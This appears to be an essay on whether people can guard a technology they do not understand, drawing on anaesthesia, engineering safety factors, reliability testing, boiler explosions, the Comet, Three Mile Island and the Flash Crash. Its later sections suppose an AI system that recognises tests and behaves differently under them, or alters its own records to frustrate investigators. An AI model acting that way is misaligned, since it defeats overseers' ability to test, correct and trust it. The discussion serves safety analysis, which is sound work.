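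Anaesthetics became much safer while this question remained open. Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954) examined nearly 600,000 anaesthetics given at ten university hospitals between 1948 and 1952 and found one anaesthetic death per 1,560 patients. By their count, anaesthesia killed 2.4 times as many people as polio did in 1952. *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21 million anaesthetics. The table gives its estimates of deaths due to anaesthesia alone, per million anaesthetics, with countries grouped by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income.

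| Period | All countries | Higher-index countries | Lower-index countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 1970s | 357 | 357 | not reported |
| 1970s–80s | 52 | 32 | 101 |
| 1990s–2000s | 34 | 25 | 141 |

Patients in the later decades were also sicker before their operations, so healthier patients do not explain the fall in deaths. But drugs, training and surgery all changed over the same years, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. Deaths did not fall in the lower-index countries. The mechanism of anaesthesia is equally obscure in rich and poor hospitals, so something else must account for the difference, presumably staff, training and equipment.

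Gravenstein's list of what anaesthetists monitor includes the patient's blood pressure, temperature, the electrical activity of the heart, and the gases the patient breathes in and out. Alarms sound if a ventilator comes loose, and connectors stop staff from attaching the wrong gas cylinder. None of these devices tracks what the anaesthetic is doing to a receptor, and most of them are there to keep the patient safe rather than to adjust how deeply unconscious the patient is.

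Watching patients is of limited use if nobody counts how many there are. In 1896 a short note, *The Risks of Anesthesia*, reported 61 anaesthetic deaths in the United Kingdom over the past year, 52 of them from chloroform. It pointed out that these figures did not show chloroform was more dangerous, because nobody knew how many patients had received each drug. If 52 times as many people had breathed chloroform as nitrous oxide, 52 deaths from chloroform and one from nitrous oxide would mean the drugs were equally safe.

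Anaesthesia is still weaker evidence against P2 than it looks. Much of the monitoring is for a shortage of oxygen or a failing circulation, and physiologists understand both very well. The mystery is why the patient is unconscious, which is the drug's benefit. When the harm itself was mysterious, doctors did much worse. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology*, a dispute over whether chloroform was more dangerous than ether lasted some 60 years. It ended when researchers showed that light chloroform anaesthesia combined with a surge of adrenaline could throw the heart into a fatal rhythm. So a guardian can protect people from a technology without knowing how it works, but this is far easier if the guardian knows how it kills them.

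### Designing for failures nobody has foreseen

Semmelweis learned about gaps in his rule when patients died. Engineers try to build things that withstand failures they have not yet seen. Hansson describes four principles that engineers use in many fields, which differ in how much a designer has to know.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard rather than containing it. A builder who uses fireproof material does not have to keep flammable material cool. The builder must know that fire is the danger but does not need to foresee every way a fire could start.

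A bridge has a safety factor of 2 if engineers calculate that it can carry twice the greatest load they expect. The reserve protects against heavier traffic and weaker steel than expected, which engineers can often describe with probabilities. Hansson reports that it is also meant to cover errors in the theory, human mistakes and unknown ways of failing. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could include a correction for the possibility that it is wrong, but extra strength still helps. If an unknown chemical process weakens a bridge by 30 percent, one with a factor of 2 can still carry 1.4 times its greatest expected load, while one with a factor of 1.2 can carry only 0.84 times that load and may fall. The protection is limited because engineers choose separate factors for separate mechanisms of failure. A reserve against overloading may do little for metal that cracks after years of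 vibration.

With negative feedback, a system shuts itself down when something goes wrong, even if its designer did not foresee the cause. A dead man's handle stops a train when the driver lets go, whether the driver has fallen asleep or had a stroke. The handle would not help if the driver slumped forward onto it. The designer also has to know a safe state for the system to return to. Stopping is usually safe for a train but not for an aircraft in flight.

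The fourth principle is to use several independent barriers. Sweden plans to seal its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay, and bury them deep in rock. If a canister fails for a reason nobody foresaw, the clay may still hold the waste. The builders of the *Titanic* instead trusted a hull that could float with four of its sixteen compartments flooded, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

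Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has a convincing calculation that a new ship cannot sink. By that calculation, lifeboats would cost more than 1,000 million dollars for each life they could be expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The same reasoning could justify a second set of lifeboats and then a third, and Hansson gives no formula for when to stop, leaving the decision to the engineer's judgement. But unlike a stronger hull, the first set of lifeboats is still useful if everyone was wrong about the hull.

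Barriers multiply protection only if they fail independently. Suppose each of three barriers fails once in 1,000 emergencies. If their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together once in a billion emergencies. If a shared weakness defeats all three once in 100,000 emergencies, they will fail together about 10,000 times as often. Shared weaknesses are hardest to rule out when nobody understands the system. Software engineers sometimes have separate teams write the same program, hoping the versions won't contain the same mistakes. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

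### Accuracy in place of explanation

In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London says it is a mistake to insist that diagnostic software be explainable if this means accepting a less accurate program. He draws this lesson from the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled account of why it works. Meanwhile, plausible theories have led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London thinks doctors should ask whether careful tests have shown a program to be accurate at the particular task they want it for.

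Suppose 1,000 people have an early cancer. A program whose reasoning doctors can follow finds 850 of them, and an opaque one finds 920 with no more false alarms. A hospital that chose the first program for its explanations would miss 70 more cancers, and it is hard to see what those 70 patients would gain in return.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had developed a more general theory, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, people can know that there is a tree outside the window without knowing any optics. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist can likewise be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation that nobody can follow step by step, if the simulation is reliable. Scientists can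 assess reliability by checking the program, comparing its results with measurements, and testing whether the results hold up when the model's assumptions change. They can also draw on the record of similar simulations and on expert knowledge.

This list shows that relying on an opaque process need not be mere faith. But much of it depends on somebody understanding the subject, because an expert must decide which assumptions are reasonable to vary and which earlier simulations are similar enough to count. For a technology that nobody understands, we would have to rely mainly on comparing results with measurements.

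*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is shallow when a bank could explain why its system refused a customer credit but chooses not to, standard when the bank's own analysts don't know why either, and deep when analysts cannot possibly know what a system might do. Müller's example of deep opacity is personal data. Suppose a hospital publishes patient records with the names removed, and for ten years nobody manages to identify a patient. This shows that known methods have failed, but a new method, or another dataset combined with the first, could identify patients tomorrow. Müller concludes that people cannot give informed consent to such uses of their data, and that nobody can guarantee their anonymity.

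Müller also argues that opacity worries people because they want reasons. Someone who asks why a bank refused her credit wants to know whether it judged her fairly. A program could predict defaults accurately and still count her nationality against her, so accuracy alone would not settle her complaint. Müller seems right, but her complaint is more about fair treatment than safety. A patient is safer if an opaque program finds her cancer in time, even if nobody can explain how it did so.

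Müller himself describes a safeguard, differential privacy, that works under deep opacity. It adds random noise to data so that no method of analysis can recover much about any one person. In one version, each person in a survey tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads and gives a random answer if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether someone has used an illegal drug. A user says yes three times in four and a non-user once in four. If 40 percent of a large sample say yes, researchers can work out that about 30 percent are users. But one person's yes can at most triple the odds that she is a user, so a 10 percent suspicion should rise to 25 percent. This limit holds for any method of analysing the answer, including those nobody has invented yet.

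The guarantee covers only that answer, and it weakens if researchers keep asking. Five yeses, each with a fresh coin toss, can raise the odds by a factor of 243. But the example shows that people who understand the noise can sometimes put a limit on what an unknown method could achieve.

### How much testing would be enough?

London's argument depends on tests, and for rare failures the main obstacle is the number of tests needed. Suppose a device fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If *np* is 3, this chance is about 5 percent. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*.

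If 3,000 operations take place without a death, the death rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Bainbridge and colleagues used it to decide which studies of anaesthesia to include, requiring at least 3,000 patients. Confirming a rate no higher than 34 per million would take about 88,000 anaesthetics without a death, and a large health service can collect that many.

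Aircraft control software is a harder case. A common target for the most critical systems is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to show that software meets this target. That would take one computer more than 340,000 years, or 1,000 computers in parallel more than 340 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

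Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish such reliability in practice. They found that even models that extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix faults would require excessive testing. In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini considered combining different kinds of evidence in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They thought this would raise the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to validate ultra-high dependability.

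A clean record proves little when testers know nothing else about a system. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of running for another *s* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000.

This limit is the best support so far for P2. Aircraft makers can sell a new wing without first flying it for three billion hours because they know how metal behaves, calculate the forces on the wing and load a sample until it breaks. Their understanding replaces most of the testing they would otherwise need. If nobody understands a technology, people may still be able to show that it rarely causes common kinds of harm, but they have no practical way to show by testing alone that a catastrophe is extremely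 unlikely.

### What made ignorance tolerable

Semmelweis and the anaesthetists could learn from results because their circumstances were favourable in five ways. First, they met the danger repeatedly. Semmelweis's clinic saw about 265 new mothers a month on average, so a change in mortality was visible within weeks.

The harm was also visible because women with childbed fever usually died within days and in the same hospital. When the hospital moved sick women elsewhere, its records immediately became misleading. Most of the studies that Bainbridge and colleagues collected counted only deaths during the operation or in the next day or two. An anaesthetic that caused deaths ten years later would have looked safe in those studies.

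The threat stayed much the same as well. Chlorine that worked in June still worked in December, so what doctors had learned remained true. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) points out that developers may retrain a machine-learning system within weeks or months, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. A million hours of testing on the old version might then provide little evidence about the new one.

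After eleven women died in Vienna in October 1847, the clinic changed its rule for the women who came afterwards. If the first failure kills everyone the safeguard was meant to protect, nobody is left to benefit from a better rule. Safeguards also work better when someone can stop a failure while it is still small. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has to check the video before acting may catch the mistake, but if the system controls an autonomous weapon that has moved out of radio range, there may be nobody who can stop the attack.

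Finally, childbed fever and chloroform were not adversaries, and their dangers did not change when doctors were measuring them. A restaurant owner, however, may clean the kitchen only when an inspection is due, and customers would then learn little from a hundred spotless inspections about the kitchen on other days. The rule of three assumes that failure is as likely in use as it was in the tests. An adversary who can recognise a test can pass three billion hours of testing and fail in the first hour afterwards, so the rule puts no limit on the chance of failure in use.

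Some safeguards work without earlier failures to learn from, or against someone trying to defeat them. Lifeboats do not depend on earlier shipwrecks, and random noise added to survey data protects respondents from an analyst who is trying to identify them. But whoever chooses such measures in advance must know what they have to withstand or contain. People who lack that knowledge and cannot learn from failures are in a much worse position than Semmelweis, who did not know about germs but could see that fewer patients died when doctors washed their hands.

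## What happened when earlier technologies outgrew their safety rules?

People usually write safety rules for the machines they already have. If engineers then build something hotter, faster or more tightly connected, the old rules can stay in force but protect hardly anyone. This happened with steam boilers, the first jet airliner, nuclear power stations and the American stock market. In each case the people in charge thought their safeguards worked, learned that they did not, and eventually wrote better ones. Optimists about new technology often cite such recoveries, which raises the questions of what made them possible and whether a technology beyond human comprehension would allow another.

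### Steam boilers

James Watt's steam engines ran at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Watt opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, described what followed in her 1992 essay *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

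Engineers fitted the new boilers with a valve that let steam out when the pressure rose too far and a lead plug that was supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. They assumed that they knew what made boilers burst and that operators would behave sensibly. Leveson argues that both assumptions were wrong. Engineers had learned a great deal about how steam behaves in an engine's cylinder, but little about how pressure builds up in a boiler or how corrosion weakens one. Operators were poorly trained, and owners could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

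Many boiler explosions happened on American steamboats, where the US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. People learned from the explosions that the valves and plugs were not enough, but not why. One popular theory was that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then blew up.

Between 1831 and 1836, a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used government money to test theories about why steam boilers exploded, at one point blowing up boilers in a quarry. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that the team disproved the hydrogen theory and showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. This helps explain why safety valves had disappointed people. A valve opens at a set pressure, so it doesn't protect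 a boiler whose metal has become too weak to withstand even lower pressures.

Congress first tried to regulate steamboat boilers in 1838. Inspectors had to examine them twice a year, but the law gave no criteria for the examination, and an inspector's only income was the five dollars the boat's owner paid him each time. The oversight was largely nominal, because many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful look at the outside of a boiler revealed almost nothing.

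A second law, in 1852, gave inspectors a better test. Each year they had to fill the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure and see whether it held. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would split in the test without exploding. Inspectors could see the result without knowing any theory of steam. The law also capped the working pressure, introduced licences for engineers, and required a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device that the Treasury introduced under the act, as a failure of scientific technology.

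In the traditional history, which Leveson follows, steamboat explosions got steadily worse until Congress passed an effective law. Langlois and colleagues think this history repeats a mistake people made about chloroform, because it is based on deaths without accounting for how many people were exposed. They estimate that the western rivers had about one explosion for every 20 million person-miles of travel in the late 1820s, and about one for every 110 million by the late 1840s, before that law. The number of explosions stayed high because far more people were travelling.

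One analysis found that the 1838 US steamboat safety law had no measurable effect on boiler explosions. After the 1852 law, explosions occurred at a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. Something else could have changed at about the same time, but the drop fits 1852 better than the other years tested.

Much of the earlier improvement in steamboat safety came from craftsmen who could not have explained why it worked. Steamboats tended to explode at or near the dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal weakened in the heat. Rivermen knew that low water and explosions went together, though they did not know why. In the years before 1852, many boats got a separate "doctor pump", which kept the water flowing while the boat stood still.

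This looks like more evidence against P2, the premise that protection requires comprehension. But Langlois and colleagues also suggest that government research, once people read it, may have done more for safety than government rules. The Franklin Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that quoted the Institute's at length, and practical people finally had a reasonable account of why boilers burst.

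Leveson told the story because she thought software was in the same state as the early boilers, with invention well ahead of the science. She recommended, among other things, keeping safety systems simple. A Canadian nuclear plant had a computerised shutdown system of about 6,000 lines of code, which engineers could check by several methods. The system then under review for Sizewell B in England had 100,000 lines and combined running the reactor with shutting it down. In her view, people must be able to comprehend the safeguard. P4, the premise about machine guardians, is stricter because it requires somebody to comprehend the technology that the machine is guarding.

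### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to hold air at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Every flight stretched the fuselage and let it relax again, and metal that goes through this often enough will crack, a process engineers call fatigue.

The rules of the time mainly required a pressurised cabin to be strong. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains that a cabin had to be designed for twice its working pressure and pass a test at 1.33 times that pressure. The fatigue requirements were the same as for aircraft without a pressurised cabin. De Havilland exceeded these requirements by designing the cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and testing a prototype fuselage at up to twice the working pressure.

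After regulators began to publish fatigue requirements for pressurised cabins in the summer of 1953, the company put the same prototype through 16,000 more pressure cycles before it failed at the corner of a window. This seemed reassuring, since the Comet had a planned life of 10,000 flights. But the earlier overloading had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been overloaded in this way, and their fuselages could crack after about 1,000 flights.

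In January 1954 a Comet airliner that had made 1,290 pressurised flights broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland modified the fleet "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The changes addressed fatigue in the wing but not in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet, which had made only 900 pressurised flights, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

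Investigators at Farnborough then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and simulated flights by pumping more water into the cabin and out again. Meanwhile, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, crews flew another Comet to try to reproduce the stresses that had destroyed the first. The fuselage in the tank, which had already made 1,230 real flights, failed at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated ones. The investigators now knew what kind of damage to look for. They worked out where the matching piece of the Elba aircraft should have fallen, and searchers in the new area found it within hours, with clear marks of fatigue.

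British rules from 1956 required manufacturers to run the fatigue test on a complete cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. Designers also moved away from the "safe-life" principle De Havilland had used, which means calculating how long a part will last and replacing it before then. Boeing and others preferred "fail-safe" design, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. This approach had gaps too, and in 1977 a Boeing 707 designed this way crashed after fatigue broke off its right tailplane. The modern standard, damage tolerance, requires that an aircraft with an undetected crack can fly safely until an inspection finds it.

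The engineers who wrote that standard had accepted that they would miss things. They no longer had to predict where every crack would start, but they did have to know roughly how fast cracks grow in order to schedule inspections. De Havilland had built in an unusually large reserve of strength, but the test that proved it also hid the fatigue.

### Three Mile Island

American regulators used to license nuclear plants based on whether they could withstand a short list of serious accidents. They focused mostly on a large break in the cooling pipes, which automatic systems would have to respond to before operators could do much. It seemed reasonable to assume that a plant that could survive the worst accidents could also handle smaller ones.

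On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened, as it should have, and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the controls signaled the valve to close, whether or not it closed. The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the operators relied on this light and disregarded other signs of a leak. The instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but the Commission noted that nothing showed directly that the two together meant the water was turning to steam.

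The operators believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. A larger leak would have been easier to recognise. Much of the reactor's core melted, although the building around it contained most of the radioactive material.

Conditions in the control room at Three Mile Island also made problems hard to notice. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that he had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit, and a maintenance tag covered one of the lights that the operators needed. Leveson adds that the computer printing the alarms fell hours behind, and thinks it unfair that the operators took most of the blame.

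After the accident, regulators required instruments that showed whether the relief valve was really open and how close the water was to boiling. They also changed the emergency procedures, which had required operators to identify an accident before they could look up how to respond. The new procedures start from symptoms, such as too little water in the core, and tell operators how to restore cooling, so a crew can follow them for some time without knowing what has gone wrong.

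### Must some accidents be incomprehensible?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine *interactive complexity* with *tight coupling*, even with better instruments and procedures. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack in which to stop or improvise. A nuclear plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can take place next week.

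In such a plant, small failures will eventually combine in unexpected ways. Perrow claimed that operators then cannot understand what is happening for some critical period, and that they have to act during this period because the system is tightly coupled. Extra safety devices may make things worse, because they add parts that can interact. He also thought that no way of organising the staff could solve the problem, because operators need the freedom to use their own judgement when facing surprises, but a tightly coupled process requires everyone to follow central instructions exactly. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power.

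If Perrow is right, P3, the premise that monitoring takes comprehension, applies even to a technology that people can eventually understand. Two hours of confusion may be enough for monitoring to fail, and an explanation from investigators a year later comes too late to save the reactor.

From the 1980s, Berkeley researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts replied to Perrow by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. On an American aircraft carrier, young crews land jets on a short moving deck beside fuel and bombs, and most of the crew leave within a few years. By Perrow's standards, this should go wrong all the time. The researchers attributed the good record to constant practice, to several people watching each critical step, and to a habit of reporting mistakes without fear of punishment. They also found that officers gave the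 orders on an ordinary day, but even the most junior person on deck could stop a landing if something looked wrong. If that is right, an organisation can be centralised at some moments and decentralised at others.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He had expected the optimists to do better, but concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. In one episode from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the signal for war instead, and pilots were preparing to take off in nuclear-armed aircraft when an officer stopped them. The alarm system was itself a safeguard, and it had brought the pilots close to the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

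Both theories are hard to refute. Perrow offered no scale for complexity or coupling, and a long safe record does not contradict a prediction that an accident will happen eventually. The Berkeley researchers could always say that an organisation which had an accident was not a highly reliable one. Their examples also come from work that people repeat thousands of times with machines whose designers understand them. An aircraft carrier's safety record is therefore weak evidence of what a careful organisation could do with a machine that nobody understood.

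Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory less well than he thought. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors then warned colleagues that it could happen again with worse results, but the warning did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued that poor management explains the accident better than complexity does. Three Mile Island is a poor example of a technology beyond human comprehension, because someone had understood the danger beforehand, but it does show that such understanding is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it.

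### Twenty minutes on the stock market

After share prices crashed in October 1987, American exchanges agreed to halt all share trading if the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell far enough in a day. In 2010, only a fall of 10 percent or more would trigger these market-wide circuit breakers. They suited a broad decline lasting hours, when a long halt would give people time to think.

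By 2010, computers did much of the trading, across many exchanges at once. An order for one share could set off orders for others within milliseconds. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow lost about 5.5 percent in five minutes, then regained almost all of that in about a minute and a half. Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), put the day's greatest fall at 9.16 percent in her Senate testimony, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. None of the circuit breakers tripped, and so late in the afternoon the rules would not have halted trading even after a 10 percent fall.

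A fund manager used a program to sell E-minis, futures contracts whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that quotes the official summary, puts the transaction at $4.1 billion. The program paced its sales by how much other people were trading, regardless of price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade press report, says the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45.

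At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011), an educational body for the futures industry, explains that the pause began just as the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day, and that traders could still enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete trades. When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. In slides prepared later that month, staff of CFTC and SEC (2010), the regulators of futures and shares, also date the rebound from the pause.

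The five-second pause probably helped, though we cannot tell from one episode how far prices would have fallen without it. The safeguard operates when prices are moving violently, so some recovery might often follow anyway. But the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market, so prices did not recover merely because the original seller had finished.

The pause did not depend on anyone knowing why prices were falling. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC did not publish their final account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), until 30 September. They had many trades to examine; Schapiro told the Senate that there had been more than 17 million in listed shares in a single hour. Many people blamed high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. But *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed records from the E-mini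 market, found that these firms traded much as they had on the three previous days and did not cause the crash.

But the pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept collapsing after it. One share that began and ended the day above $40 sold at one point for a penny. Some of the damage may have come from investors' own safeguards. A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell a share once its price drops to a chosen level, which protects an investor well enough if few others are selling. On 6 May, such orders may have added to the selling and gone through at absurd prices. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving too fast. Some people thought this helped by attracting buyers, while others thought it sent sellers to exchanges that had not slowed down.

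Regulators and exchanges responded by making the safeguards faster and more specific. Under the new rules, trading in a share would stop on every American exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* describes the first version as a trial covering only the 500 companies in the main index, with changes possible at the end. An official advisory committee thought the Chicago pause had worked well, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports its warning that five seconds might be too short if important news broke. In 2013 the exchanges also lowered the first market-wide threshold to 7 percent, and falls of that size triggered trading halts on four days in March 2020.

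### Why people could rebuild the rules

People recovered from all of these failures partly because the failures were limited. A burst boiler killed dozens of people, but Congress could still pass a law afterward. A plane crash can't be undone, but after the Flash Crash, exchanges could undo some of the harm by cancelling trades in 326 securities whose prices had moved by 60 percent or more. This was only roughly fair, since someone who had sold at half price got nothing back, and some people who had bought during the panic lost their bargains.

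The failures also left evidence that investigators could trust, and in two cases investigators could reproduce the failure deliberately. The Franklin Institute burst boilers in a quarry, and Farnborough burst a fuselage in a tank. It helped that the authorities could ground the Comet during the tests, since airlines had other aircraft. Four years passed before a new version carried passengers.

These examples are not a fair sample, because a technology that wiped out humanity would have left no historians to study it. We can therefore infer little from four recoveries about how often recovery happens, and even less about technologies that could do far more damage than a boiler. The examples do show that people can start with bad rules and poor understanding and still end up with good protection, though only after considerable harm to early passengers.

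The four cases are also hard to use against the numbered argument because in all of them people came to understand what had gone wrong, often within a year or two. P5 supposes a technology that exceeds human comprehension, so nobody would reach that understanding. The only measures that would still help are those that worked without an explanation, such as the water test, the doctor pump, the symptom-based procedures and the five-second pause. But each of these, like the dead man's handle on a train, needed somebody who knew what a safe state looked like.

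### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that societies are badly placed to control a technology at any stage. Early on, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. In the early twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

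Watt warned about high-pressure boilers from the beginning, and he was right. But he also sold low-pressure engines, and Trevithick complained that Watt and his partner were exaggerating the danger to harm a competitor. Onlookers had little way to tell whether the warning was sound or just commercial. By the time deaths had confirmed the danger, steamboats were essential to trade on the western rivers, where passenger traffic grew from about 31 million miles in 1825 to 1.4 billion in 1852. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one boiler bill, said he had never been in an accident on a steamboat and always asked on boarding whether the machinery was in good order.

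The dilemma does not always hold. People can sometimes learn about a technology's faults early. If de Havilland had tested a fresh fuselage in a water tank in 1951, it would probably have found the cracks before any passenger flew. People can also keep control for longer by planning to revise their decisions, as the SEC did when it introduced the new circuit breakers as a trial. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose faults show up quickly and are easy to correct. His advice is good but hard to follow when firms or countries are racing, because each fears that a rival will choose a technology that is harder to correct and win.

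The dilemma does serious harm when people come to depend heavily on a technology before they know enough about it. The Comet's fault appeared while few Comets were in service. A technology that spread through an economy in two or three years could become indispensable before an ordinary investigation had finished. If nobody could ever comprehend the technology, people would lose control of it as it spread, without gaining the knowledge that wider use usually brings.

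### When the technology adapts

People have long adapted to safety rules. Steamboat crews tampered with safety valves, so Congress wanted one valve on each boat locked. Traders send their orders elsewhere when one exchange slows down. But a boiler behaved the same way on inspection day as on any other day, and a cracked window frame provided the same evidence to everyone who examined it.

Some machines already fail this condition because people have built them to cheat. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Like the Comet prototype, the tested car differed from those in service, but this time the difference was deliberate. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the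 problem by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, which the software did not detect as a test.

Regulators could fix the Volkswagen problem because the software followed fixed rules written by its engineers, and investigators had access to both the software and the engineers. An AI system that learned to recognise tests might rely on signs that nobody had put there, and learn new ones when the tests changed. The remedy for De Havilland's mistake was simply to test a fuselage that had not been through the earlier tests, but this would not work for a system that behaves differently because it is being tested.

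Investigating accidents also becomes harder. Investigators at Farnborough could reconstruct the Elba crash from wreckage because the aircraft had no way to alter it. If a system can alter its own records, or behave well while people are trying to reproduce a failure, investigators need evidence from outside its control, such as logs on a separate machine or measurements of its effects. They may still be able to get that evidence, but each of the four recoveries began with people finding out what had gone wrong, and a technology that adapts to its overseers could interfere with that step even when the failure was small.

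## Do mathematical results rule out guarding against a more capable system?

Engineers can prepare for most of the few ways a boiler can fail, but a system more capable than its guardians may be able to do far more than they have prepared for. Some people have concluded from several mathematical results that the guardians must then fail. If any of these results did imply this, safeguarding against such a system would be impossible, however well people had recovered from earlier accidents.

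### Having enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. According to the law, any regulator, meaning a person or device working to keep an outcome steady, needs enough different responses for the disturbances it must counter.

Suppose a gardener wants her greenhouse to be the same temperature every night. The outside temperature is one of nine values, from 12 to 20 degrees. She can run a fan that makes the greenhouse 3 degrees cooler than outside, run a heater that makes it 3 degrees warmer, or do neither. The table shows the inside temperature for each choice, with her best choice for each night in bold.

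| Outside | Fan | Neither | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 12 | **15** |
| 13 | 10 | 13 | **16** |
| 14 | 11 | 14 | **17** |
| 15 | 12 | **15** | 18 |
| 16 | 13 | **16** | 19 |
| 17 | 14 | **17** | 20 |
| 18 | **15** | 18 | 21 |
| 19 | **16** | 19 | 22 |
| 20 | **17** | 20 | 23 |

No temperature appears twice in the same column, so if she uses one response for two outside temperatures, she gets two different results. With nine outside temperatures and three responses, she must use at least one response for three or more temperatures, so at least three different results remain. By the same reasoning, if an AI system could cause a million different disturbances and its guardians had ten responses, at least 100,000 outcomes would remain.

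Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and nine equally likely temperatures have about 3.2 bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R | D) − H(R)

Here H(R | D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance. It is zero for a gardener who always responds to the same weather in the same way. Her three responses have an entropy of at most 1.6 bits, so at least 1.6 bits of uncertainty remain about the temperature inside, as much as if three temperatures were equally likely.

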